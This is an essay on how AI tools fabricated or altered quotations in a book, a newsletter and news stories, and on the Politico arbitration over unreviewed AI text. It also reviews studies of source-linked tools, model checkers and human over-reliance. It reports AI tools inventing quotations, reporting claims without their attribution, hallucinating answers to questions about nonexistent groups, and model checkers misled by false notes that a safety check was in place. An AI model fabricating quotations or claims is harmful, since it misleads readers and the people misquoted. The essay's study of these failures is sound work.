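Within a week of publication, a reporter asked Rosenbaum where he had found a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* then identified more than half a dozen misattributed or fake quotations in the sections Times reporters had reviewed. The book quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing a language model to a mirror, but she denied saying it. The book attributed two passages to *How Emotions Are Made* by the psychologist Lisa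 Feldman Barrett, who replied that they weren't in her book and were wrong. A quotation from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was genuine, but it came from a 2023 radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited.

Rosenbaum at first acknowledged "a handful" of such quotations, but in October he put the number at 26 in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026). He said the book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that editors and proofreaders had asked questions and challenged citations. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and had disclosed this in the acknowledgments. He accepted that he should have caught the errors.

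It is unclear which of the five rounds, if any, included a systematic comparison of quotations with their sources. The best evidence that one did is second-hand. According to the website AI Directory, Rosenbaum told Ars Technica that he had marked the notes that came from AI and sent them through a fact-checker and copy editors. The fact-checker may have opened every source, checked a sample, or only looked up statements that seemed doubtful. BenBella could settle this but did not respond to The New York Times, and Simon and Schuster declined to comment.

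By Rosenbaum's account, he and his editors removed the errors that were easy to notice, such as web addresses that led nowhere, false DOI numbers (the identifiers of academic papers) and quotations without a source. They missed some of the errors that "read cleanly", he wrote. This is what one would expect if people mainly investigated what looked wrong.

More rounds of this kind of reading add less protection than the number suggests. Suppose an editor who reads without the sources has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious of an invented quotation. If five editors do this independently, the chance that at least one becomes suspicious is

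1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

One checker who opens every source and notices a mismatch 90% of the time does as well as 45 of the other readings combined. These percentages are only illustrative, and treating the readings as independent overstates what they would catch together, because a quotation that sounds right to one editor will probably sound right to the next. The 4,000 tracked changes don't show that anyone checked the quotations, since some of the physicians also edited drafts and left the errors in.

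Rosenbaum also blamed the AI tools for altering quotations during editing, when they "fixed" some to supposedly improve them. If so, a fact-checker could have approved a genuine quotation that a tool later made false. Fact-checkers therefore have to compare quotations with their sources after the last round of editing, or recheck every quotation that has changed since they approved it. Editing can't easily explain all the errors, though, because Swisher and Barrett denied having said or written the passages at all.

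The reporters exposed the false quotations by old methods. They asked Rosenbaum for his source and asked the people quoted whether the words were theirs. This makes it hard to accept, at least for quotations, Rosenbaum's claim that the old standards of proofreading and fact-checking had failed to keep up with AI. Proofreading did fail, but proofreaders look for mistakes in spelling, grammar and layout. We can't say whether fact-checking failed without knowing whether anybody did it.

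Rosenbaum also knew about this weakness in the tools. Lasica's *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room* describes how he would give ChatGPT a transcript, ask for five good quotes and too often get quotes that weren't in the transcript. This is close to what Edwards described at Ars. Evidently, a writer can know that a tool makes a certain kind of error and still not check for it every time.

*The Wrong Fight over AI and Writing*, in Miller's Book Review, holds the author responsible for going back through the endnotes and checking every quotation. That would have caught the invented quotations if the author had opened the sources. Checking only that the cited publications exist would have passed the citations to Barrett's and Broussard's books, since both books are real.

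Checking even a sample of the quotations would probably have revealed the problem. The book has more than 400 citations. If it had 400 quotations, 26 of them bad, a random check of 20 would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one bad one. This is a rough estimate, because the real number of quotations may be quite different. After finding one invented quotation in the sample, a publisher would have had good reason to check the rest.

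### A newsletter, a politician and a recording

Edwards blamed a single bad day, and Rosenbaum's case involved 26 quotations in a long book, but Peter Vandermeersch made the error repeatedly. Vandermeersch is a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC who later ran the Irish division of Mediahuis, a European newspaper group, and was the group's "Journalism and Society" fellow. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reported that Menno van den Bos, a freelance journalist, had examined Vandermeersch's newsletter and found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts. In a post about a journalism project at Columbia University, Vandermeersch had attributed invented quotations to eight people. Mediahuis suspended him.

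Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate. He thought he should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted, who wrote the CJR article, objected that there had been nothing to paraphrase. The writer had searched for anything they might have said about "immersive knowledge", a phrase in Vandermeersch's quotation, and found nothing. Removing the quotation marks would therefore have left a false statement about what someone thinks. It would also have been harder to catch, because a checker can search for exact words but has to read a whole document to confirm that an idea isn't in it.

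Tobitt (2026) reported in *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication Press Gazette, that The New York Times had published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation, in words he had not used. If the summary was fair, an editor who knew Canadian politics well would have found nothing odd in it. Expertise could even have made the error harder to notice, because the editor would have recognised the opinions. Only a recording or transcript could show that the words weren't his.

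On 12 April 2026 the Liberty Times, a large Taiwanese daily, reported that Yang Chih-yu, a potential candidate for Taipei city council, had publicly confronted a rival, Hsu Fu, at a campaign event. No confrontation had taken place. The false material was in what looked like the source. According to Lingua Sinica's *Taking Liberties with AI*, the reporter, Karen Tshuà, was covering two events at once. She uploaded audio from a colleague to an AI tool and, by her account, told it only to transcribe. She then filed her story without listening to the recording again.

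An editor at the Liberty Times who carefully compared the story with the transcript might have found that they agreed. The transcript didn't match the recording, so only someone who listened to the audio, or asked a person who had been at the event, could have caught the error. Newsrooms that use automatic transcription to avoid replaying long recordings would lose some of the time they save, but they could limit this by replaying only the passages that a story relies on. For this story, an editor would have looked for the public row and found that it wasn't on the recording.

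Tshuà called the error entirely her personal failing. The paper corrected the story and expressed regret, but its statement mentioned neither AI nor any check by an editor. Hsu blamed the editors, saying that the paper's internal controls must have completely broken down. He also suspected that Tshuà had asked the tool for a more dramatic account, but he offered no proof, and this contradicts her version. His complaint about the editors is stronger, because a report of a public confrontation between two named politicians can damage both of them, and an editor could have asked Tshuà whether she had seen it herself.

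### Tying each quotation to its source

Some magazines had a procedure for catching such errors long before language models existed. In annotated fact-checking, the writer submits the draft with a note beside every quotation and factual statement. Each note gives a source outside the draft, such as a recording with a timestamp, a document with a page number, or the phone number of someone who can confirm the point. A checker who did not write the piece then compares each source with the draft, marking off the words as they match. The checker sends anything without a note back to the writer.

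Rosenbaum's book quotes the philosopher Lee McIntyre as describing efforts to undermine truth as "a form of ideological supremacy", in which people use falsehood "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value". McIntyre told The New York Times that the first phrase was accurate but that he had not said the second verbatim.

In an annotated draft, each of the two quoted phrases would need its own note. The checker would find the first phrase in the source and mark it off. A hurried checker might then assume that the second was nearby, but a careful one would search for it too. When it didn't turn up, the checker would ask Rosenbaum where he had found it. If he could point only to a chatbot's answer, the phrase would have no source and could not stay in quotation marks, however well it fitted McIntyre's views.

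The checker might then contact McIntyre, and would have to ask whether the words were his, not just whether the passage was a fair account of his position. McIntyre told the newspaper that the ideas in the quotations it had flagged were "concordant with my work", so he might well have said the account was fair, although he would have said the words were not his. He also thought one might say the same thing about his work without the quotation marks. Rosenbaum could have kept the genuine phrase as a quotation and summarized the rest in his own words.

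The same procedure would have stopped the Ars article earlier. Edwards would have had to note where in the blog post the sentence about human intent and machine output appeared, and he would have found that it wasn't there. The procedure therefore catches some errors before a checker sees the draft, provided that the writer takes the references from the source and not from the model's answer. The anonymous DARPA researcher would have caused a similar difficulty, because a checker needs a recording, a document or someone to call even when the writer keeps a source's name from readers.

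The time needed to check quotations depends on how quickly the checker can find each passage. In Lijo's model, looking up a figure in a company's accounts takes three minutes. At that rate, checking 400 citations takes 20 hours. At ten minutes each, which may be more realistic for printed books and long recordings, it takes about 67 hours, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. That is a serious expense for a small publisher, though modest next to the 15 months of human editing that Rosenbaum described. The errors led to cancelled events and a discarded podcast recording, and he had to correct the quotations in a new edition. An article that quotes one short blog post is far easier to check, because all its quotations can be compared with the post in a few minutes.

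Much of the time spent on checking goes to reconstructing references afterwards. Noting the page while copying a sentence takes a few seconds, but finding the same sentence a year later may require searching an entire book. Software can now attach source links to generated text, but somebody still has to open them. The marked-up draft also serves as a record of what the checker compared.

The method can show that a person said something, but not that what they said is true. If the checker accepts an automatic transcript as the source, as might have happened at the Liberty Times, a quotation from an invented passage in the transcript will pass the check. A writer can also supply notes of an interview that never took place, and a checker who doesn't call the supposed interviewee may not find out.

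A quotation can also mislead when its words are genuine. Suppose an engineer tells a reporter, "The bridge is safe if the council keeps lorries off it," and the article quotes her as saying, "The bridge is safe." A checker who searches the transcript for those four words will find them, but a lorry driver who relies on the quotation could be in danger. To catch this, the checker has to read the engineer's whole answer and the question that prompted it, then decide whether the article uses her words to support something she meant.

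## Tests of tools that help people check AI text

In annotated fact-checking, the writer notes a source for every statement. Some AI tools now do this themselves by producing source-linked text, in which each statement points to the passage that supposedly supports it. A language model is an opaque system, meaning that its users see its input and output but not how it produced the output. If a link leads to the right passage, a reviewer can judge whether the sentence is accurate, even though the link doesn't explain how the model arrived at it.

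### How source links work and how they fail

A typical tool searches a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question. The model writes a statement based on those passages, and the tool attaches a reference, usually a number or a link. The reviewer then opens the passage and compares it with the statement.

Suppose a council report says that a new bus lane cut journey times by 12% in the morning but lengthened them in the afternoon. A tool could go wrong in three ways:

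- It gives the 12% figure with no reference, or with one that leads nowhere. The figure is right, but the reporter has to hunt for the source.
- It links to the report but writes that the lane cut journey times by 12% overall. The source is real and doesn't support the claim.
- It writes that the lane cut morning journey times by 12% and links to those very words. The claim is true, but readers will think the lane was a success.

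The selective claim is the hardest of these to catch, especially if the tool displays only the first half of the report's sentence. *SemanticCite* (2025) lists omitted qualifications and ignored contrary results among the errors in academic citations. The reviewer has to read beyond the linked words to catch such errors.

### Three document tools and 300 documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three tools that a reporter might use to search documents. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. In July and August 2025 they put five questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to the arguments in one court case, with page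 numbers. They tested each tool with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. This produced 40 answers.

Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Hagar and colleagues think NotebookLM did better because of its citations. This is plausible, but the tools also differ in other ways. NotebookLM gave only 15 answers, and 2 with hallucinations is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 38%. Also, a single researcher marked all the answers.

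The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. Most of the hallucinations involved no invented names or numbers, though several contained fabricated quotations. More often, the models made unsupported claims about the documents, such as that an article was "written for a general audience", or left out whose opinion they were reporting. In one case, a model stated a senator's view of TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact.

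Losing an attribution is a serious error in news. If a source document says that prosecutors accuse a firm of hiding losses, and the draft says the firm hid losses, the publisher would be reporting an allegation as fact. A checker who searches the document for the claim may well find it and approve the sentence. The checker has to check who made the claim as well as whether it appears in the source.

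Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test. A related paper, *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025), tested small models that run on a newsroom's own computers and found that they could cite documents accurately, though their reliability varied. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links opened and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% led to a page that supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored just under 50%. More searching made the results worse. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% when it could use its search tools only twice to 17% when it could use them 150 times.

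These scores may be somewhat too harsh. Another model, calibrated against human review of 50 to 100 of its judgements, did the scoring and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The software also treated a link at the end of a passage as covering every unlinked sentence before it, including some the link may not have been meant to support. Even so, an editor who checks only that a link works and leads to a relevant page will miss many errors.

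Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where such errors arise. They studied three research systems in which several models pass notes to one another before one of them writes the final report. The components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the passages sampled, while a component that summarised all the results of a search together made them in 62%. The comparison is imperfect because the components ran on different models and the figures include missing references as well as false statements. The difference is still a decent reason to give a tool one document at a time when drafting a short article.

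### The trial with court files

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people often don't open source links. One remedy is to quote the source next to the statement. In the lab study reported in *Attribution Gradients* (2025), participants could expand each citation into an excerpt, and then into the sources that the excerpt cited. With this tool, they revised AI-generated claims substantially better than with a chatbot that answered questions about the papers, and with about the same effort.

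*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of a similar design, which lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford ran using debt-collection cases in Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, but it must first check that the creditor's papers meet a list of legal requirements. Court staff spend about four minutes on each file, which is about 55 pages long. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

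For each requirement, the tool picks out the relevant quotations and tables. It then looks for them in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" only after this check, with the quotations and page links beside its explanation. Because the software copies each quotation from the file instead of letting the model retype it, a paraphrase like the one in the Ars Technica article couldn't appear as a direct quotation.

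For the trial, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Both groups used the same checklist of seven requirements, but only the group with the tool saw its recommendations and quotations.

Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement on average. For five of the seven requirements, they were between 24% and 34% faster. The savings on the other two were smaller and could be due to chance. The tool helped most where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. They made 62% fewer errors on the balance owed, for example.

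The overall accuracy figure doesn't show how many defects the reviewers caught, which is what a publisher would most want to know. The published rates imply that the unaided students caught about 67 of 89 defects (75%) and the aided students about 75 (84%). That is a useful improvement, but most of the accuracy gain came from fewer false alarms. The unaided students wrongly rejected a sound requirement roughly 140 times, and the aided students roughly 75 times.

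Students who used the tool corrected most of its mistakes, but accepted some in cases that unaided students judged correctly. No group received the recommendations without the quotations, so it is unclear how much the quotations contributed. The tool alone scored within about three percentage points of the students who used it on every requirement, so a student could have gained much of the accuracy by agreeing with it.

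#### How far a legal checklist resembles an article

An editor checking whether a police statement supports the date of an arrest is doing much the same task as someone using the court's checklist to check whether a file supports the date of a last payment. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that, for names, dates and amounts that come from documents, quotations beside each claim would save an editor time without making the check worse.

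The checklist also listed what had to be in the file, so students could easily notice a missing document. Articles come with no such list, but a news desk could write one for routine stories. A court report, for example, needs the charge, the plea, the response of the accused and the date of the next hearing. The trial can't show how much such a list would help, since both groups had one, but Worledge and colleagues suspect that the checklist made the unaided students more accurate than court staff.

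The comparison is weaker for the rest of an editor's work. The court decides based on the papers in the file, while a news story may depend on an interview or on an event that no document mentions. The students also answered separate yes-or-no questions. An editor must judge whether a set of individually accurate sentences gives a fair picture, which the trial did not test.

### A second model as checker

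A publisher can also ask another model to find the errors instead of helping a person check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, then asked AI models and two commercial reviewing services to review the papers, to measure how many of the errors they would find. Some errors were false statements, and others were made by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main result.

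The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors that none of them caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every exclusion. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statement, because researchers can make a weak result look strong by reporting only the measures that worked.

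Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Many of the other comments may be right, since the original papers had flaws too. But an editor who receives 51 comments on a draft may start skimming them and miss the important ones. Litvak also used a model to match comments to planted errors, and only spot-checked the results.

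Fox and colleagues tested models that check clinical notes and found that they detected omissions much less reliably than false or altered statements. They had each model score a flawed note and a corrected version against the transcript of the consultation, and counted how often the flawed one scored lower. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the flawed note scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was a false or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. The pattern held when they switched to a model from another company.

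The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this procedure detected 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. The best ordinary set-up detected 8%, with about as many false alarms. Fox's company uses model checkers, so he had little commercial reason to make them look bad.

Models have trouble finding false statements in news copy when they have no sources to check it against. At the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara altered words and numbers in published articles to imitate mistakes the newspaper had corrected (*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, 2026). They then asked models to mark the wrong words using general knowledge. GPT-5.4 scored 52% on a measure that combines the share of the wrong words it marked with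 the share of its marks that were right. The articles were written in Japanese by people, so the score might differ for an AI draft in English. But an editor who pastes a story into a model and asks whether anything is wrong relies on much the same ability.

#### Errors that models share

A second check adds most when it fails on different errors from the first. In Litvak's test GPT-5.5 missed 29% of the errors and Refine.ink, a commercial service, missed 43%. If their misses were independent, the share that both missed would be

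0.29 × 0.43 ≈ 12%.

If Refine.ink had missed every error that GPT-5.5 missed, the share of undetected errors would have stayed at 29%, and the second check would have added nothing. If all 11 systems in Litvak's results had missed errors independently, practically none would have gone undetected, but seven did. This was partly because several of the systems were versions of the same model, and partly because all of them struggled with omissions. When Litvak ran the same model three times, the repeat runs found no new errors.

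The problem is likely to be worse when one model checks another's draft. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may have learned the same errors. If the drafting model writes a wrong date because many websites repeat it, the checking model may approve it for the same reason. Litvak's planted errors don't test this. Giving the checking model the original document should help, because it can then compare the date with the source.

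A checking model can also rely too much on a claim that someone has already dealt with a problem. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis program. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 to 19 percentage points in five of the models. False notes that a safety check was missing did not significantly reduce accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. Nobody has shown that the same happens when models check text, but if it does, a publisher shouldn't tell the checking model that a draft has passed an earlier review.

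Liu and Gao also had one model verify each note separately before it judged the code. This raised its accuracy by 12 points when the notes were false. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably work.

### When the machine's answer should appear

A reviewer who uses a model as a checker must also decide how much to trust its verdict. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested what kind of help makes people better at this. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 AI answers, about 30% of them false, about three science articles written for general readers. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation by a second model.

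| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Accepted as true | False answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Out of 100 answers, 30 are false. If people catch x of them, they accept the other 30 − x. The number of acceptances minus the number of correct judgements is 30 − 2x, because accepted true answers count in both totals. For the explanation group this gives 86.5 − 80.8 = 30 − 2x, so x is about 12, or 40% of the false answers.

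Overall accuracy barely differed between the groups, and the differences could be due to chance. People given explanations caught about half as many false answers as people given paragraphs, but offset this by accepting nearly all the true ones. This is a bad tradeoff for a publisher, because printing a false statement usually does more harm than rechecking a true one.

The experiment may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers told the explaining model to justify each answer but told participants that its explanations would show whether the answer was right. A model with neutral instructions might have misled fewer people. The researchers also excluded people who had barely opened the supporting material, so the result for paragraphs applies to reviewers who read them. On more complex answers, such as lists and summaries, participants judged more accurately with the full article than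 with the explanations.

Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which free-form explanations made people accept more wrong recommendations, and others in which explanations that pointed to evidence reduced the problem. Liu and Gao, summarising earlier experiments, add that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph explaining why a figure is right takes as much work to verify as the figure itself, but a reader shown the sentence in the annual report that contains the figure can check it in a few seconds.

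Confidence labels are an even poorer substitute for evidence. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI tools, who understood such labels in different ways. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, labels about confidence and sources had only small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed.

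Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the experiments that Liu and Gao summarise. When a machine wrote the draft, the closest an editor can come to this is to read the sources first and note what the story should say. An editor who also uses a checking model can finish their own check before reading its comments. There is little direct evidence from newsrooms for either practice, and reading the sources first takes time, though not much when they are only a few pages long.

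### An order for checking one short article

Suppose a model has drafted 400 words about a council's decision to close a swimming pool, using a council report and a recorded interview with a campaigner. The evidence for the following steps is stronger than the evidence for their exact order, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

1. **Read the sources before the draft and list what the story needs.** Here that means the decision, the vote, the closing date, the reason, the savings and the campaigner's objection. The list gives the editor a view of the story before the model's version can influence it, and makes omissions easier to find later.
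2. **Check accusations and quotations.** These can do the most harm if they are wrong. For anything the campaigner said, the editor should listen to the whole answer.
3. **Check names, numbers, dates and units against the report.** In the 234 Nikkei corrections that Iwamoto and colleagues classified, 200 concerned a wrong word or number. That count covers only mistakes by people that someone noticed, but such details are also quick to check.
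4. **Ask who is making each claim.** If the report says that officials expect to save £200,000, the draft shouldn't say that the closure will save £200,000.
5. **Compare the draft with the list.** If the report also says that the council will pay £150,000 to demolish the pool, a story that gives only the savings misleads readers, even with a correct source link.
6. **Run a second model, if at all, after the human check.** It should preferably come from a different company than the drafting model. The editor should give it the sources, have it check one claim at a time, and look at the passages it finds before its explanations.
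7. **Recheck anything that changed.** A last edit for length can remove "officials expect", and an AI editing tool can alter a quotation.

If the draft has 20 checkable statements, an editor working as fast as the people in Irons and colleagues' experiment would take about 11 minutes to compare them with the right paragraphs, or about 15 minutes to compare them with the full document. Reading the report and replaying the interview would take extra time. An editor with only five minutes should check the accusations and quotations first, and hold the story if any of them can't be confirmed.

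## The Politico arbitration over unreviewed AI text

In 2024 and 2025, Politico, an American political news organisation, released two AI products whose text reached readers before any editor had approved it. Its journalists' union said this broke their contract and took the dispute to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker rules on what a union contract requires. In November 2025, the arbitrator agreed with the union.

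Most of what is publicly known about the arbitrator's ruling, called an award, comes from the union, which won the case. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) summarises the findings and quotes a couple of sentences from the award. Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025) attributes the same findings to the union. Management's arguments are better documented, because Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, obtained a transcript of the hearing.

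### Two products that bypassed the editors

During the Democratic convention in August 2024, Politico began showing AI-written "Live Summaries" of events on its homepage. Staff had an hour's warning, according to Futurism. According to the union's account of the arbitration award, the summaries ran at the top of the page without human editing and outside the normal content system. In most newsrooms, editors use that system to open, change and publish stories, so text that bypasses it can go online without anyone deciding to publish it.

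Futurism reported that the summaries contained invented quotations, misspelled names, and terms that Politico's stylebook bars, such as "criminal migrants". NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) adds that one summary misattributed political actions. Politico removed errors without publishing a correction, so readers who had seen the false version were not told it was wrong.

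MediaPost's *AI Fail* differs slightly, describing the tool, LETO, as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. The two accounts could both be true if editors read the summaries after they appeared and fixed the errors they noticed, in which case each error would have reached readers before editors. Politico used LETO again for the vice-presidential debate that October, after the union had filed its first grievance.

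The second product, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive service for people who follow policy professionally. When a subscriber asked for a report on a topic, the tool wrote about 500 words from Politico's archive, with a headline and citations to articles by named reporters, and no editor saw the result.

Politico's journalists tested the tool by asking what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. According to *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025), the tool replied that the weavers wanted stronger data-privacy rules and that the plumbers supported Senator Ted Cruz's bill on taxing tips. The policy debates were real, and the paragraph about the weavers included a citation.

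A lobbyist is unlikely to ask a trick question about left-handed plumbers, but might well ask what position a real trade association has taken on a bill when it has taken none. If the tool's answer relied on that false premise as well, it would be just as false and much more believable.

Another report said that Indiana Republicans were considering a special session "with the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The tool had probably drawn on an article from the weeks before the decision, when the sentence would have been accurate. If so, the report matched its source, and a checker comparing the two would have caught the error only by also looking at the article's date.

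The union picked these examples to win a dispute, and neither side has published an error rate for either product. But management didn't defend the output. Deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz was asked at the hearing whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles, and he said no, because the information "does not reflect reality" (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*).

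### What the contract required

The union, PEN Guild, represented about 270 journalists at Politico and its energy and environment title, E&E News. It negotiated for 20 months before reaching its first contract, a three-year agreement, in 2024, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. Two of the contract's AI provisions mattered in the dispute.

The first required 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before Politico introduced certain new tools. In The A.V. Club's *Politico staff gear up for legal battle with management over AI*, the union's chair, Ariel Wittenberg, describes these tools as technology that will "materially and substantively" affect members' job duties. NewsGuild's summary also includes tools that could lead to layoffs. Good-faith bargaining obliges a company to negotiate seriously but doesn't give the union a veto.

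The other provision set standards for AI that Politico or its employees used to assist "in their newsgathering, such as the collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". Such use had to comply with Politico's "standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight", according to the text in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*. The union sometimes described the provision more broadly, as a promise that any AI-generated content would meet the standards for human reporting. The clause mentions only newsgathering, which gave management grounds to dispute that broader reading.

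Sixty days' notice could have improved accuracy as well as protecting jobs. It would have given people who knew the subject two months to test each tool with questions like the one about basket weavers, which takes a minute to type. But the duty to give notice depends on how a tool affects jobs, not on how often it is wrong. Politico could perhaps introduce an unreliable tool without notice if the tool didn't change anyone's duties.

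### Management's defence and the award

Politico said subscribers had requested a customisable summary of its content more than any other feature, and were thrilled with the early results. It told users that Report-Builder was still in beta testing, and its product team fixed some errors that the newsroom reported, including the one about Roe v. Wade. Management compared the tool to a search engine for Politico's existing reporting. Schatz said it sat "outside the newsroom", because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output. "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article," he said.

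This argument has some merit. Nobody expects an editor to approve each page of search results, and a professional who knows that a report is experimental can open the cited articles before relying on it. A publisher also needs to try out new products, and early versions will have faults.

The comparison with a search engine fails on the union's own example, though. An archive search for the Basket Weavers Guild should have returned nothing, which would have been correct. Report-Builder instead wrote new claims and presented them under Politico's brand, with its reporters' work as support. Subscribers could tell from the beta label that the tool might be wrong, but not which sentences were wrong. Politico could also have run the same experiment with its own staff before offering the tool to customers.

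Schatz's point about the newsroom is also somewhat circular. The contract required human oversight of AI in newsgathering, but he gave the lack of editorial review as a reason the newsroom's standards didn't apply, which would let a company avoid the requirement by failing to meet it.

The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract with both products by failing to provide notice, a chance to bargain or human oversight. He described some of Report-Builder's material as "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. He wrote that AI was the clear winner if speed mattered more than accuracy, but that when judged on accuracy and accountability, AI "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

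His reasoning on newsgathering is harder to establish. AI CERTs' *Labor Contracts Shape AI Rollouts After Landmark Ruling* reports that he counted capturing a live feed and publishing summaries of it as newsgathering, whichever department ran the software. The article is poor evidence because it gives no source for this, reads as if a model wrote it, and comes from a company that sells professional certifications. But the reported reasoning does fit the contract, since software that takes in a convention speech and summarises it is collecting, recording and organising information.

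Report-Builder is a less obvious case because it worked from articles that reporters had already researched and published. "Organization" and "maintenance" of information could cover an archive, but "newsgathering" ordinarily means work done before publication, and management could reasonably have relied on that meaning. The union says the arbitrator found that both products lacked the required oversight, so he evidently rejected management's reading. His reasons for doing so don't appear in the sentences the union has quoted.

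### What the ruling left open

The arbitrator ruled that Politico could not avoid its promise of human oversight by leaving its editors out of the process. The arbitrator found no human editing of the summaries and no editorial review of the reports, so there was no need to decide how much oversight was enough.

If Politico had paid an editor to glance at each live summary for ten seconds, the union could have argued that this was not real oversight, and management could have argued that the contract required nothing more. The European Union has a legal test for sufficient review, but the Politico clause contains only the words "human oversight". The physicians in the portal experiment gave their drafts more than a glance and still missed most of the errors.

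The phrase "as used in these instances" also limits the arbitrator's comparison with human work. He compared unedited machine text with journalism that normally goes through editors, so he had no reason to decide whether a machine's draft would be as accurate as a reporter's if the same careful editor reviewed both.

The NewsGuild called the decision an important precedent for the American news industry. Other arbitrators may find it persuasive, but a private award binds only the parties, and a newsroom whose contract has no such clause gains no rights from it. Most American journalists have no union contract. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review, only about one in six of those employed at news outlets belonged to a union. The magazine also reports that an executive at the newspaper chain McClatchy said the company would put reporters' bylines on AI-generated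 content wherever a union contract didn't prohibit it.

After the award, Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would follow through on their commitments. They also wrote that the company had to adapt quickly and did "not plan on being left behind". The two sides then negotiated a remedy, agreeing in May 2026 that Politico would shut down Report-Builder and not revive Live Summaries, as NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced.

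The union won completely on these two products. But Politico agreed to withdraw them rather than fix them, so nobody had to work out what adequate review of either would have involved.

### Reviewing text that a subscriber orders

Politico could have held each Live Summary until an editor approved it, because every visitor to the homepage saw the same text. At the speed of the people in Irons and colleagues' experiment, an editor with the relevant passages at hand could check a summary with five factual statements in about three or four minutes. Finding those passages in a live broadcast would take longer. The summaries would have appeared later, and the tool would have had to produce them no faster than editors could review them.

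Report-Builder's output is harder to review because each report is generated only when a subscriber asks for it. An editor could still check each report before delivery. A 500-word report with about 25 checkable statements would take 14 to 19 minutes at the same speed, so one editor could check 22 to 30 reports in seven hours of uninterrupted work. Subscribers who pay premium prices might accept a reliable report within the hour. But the product would then be a research service with machine-written drafts, and Politico had promised instant reports.

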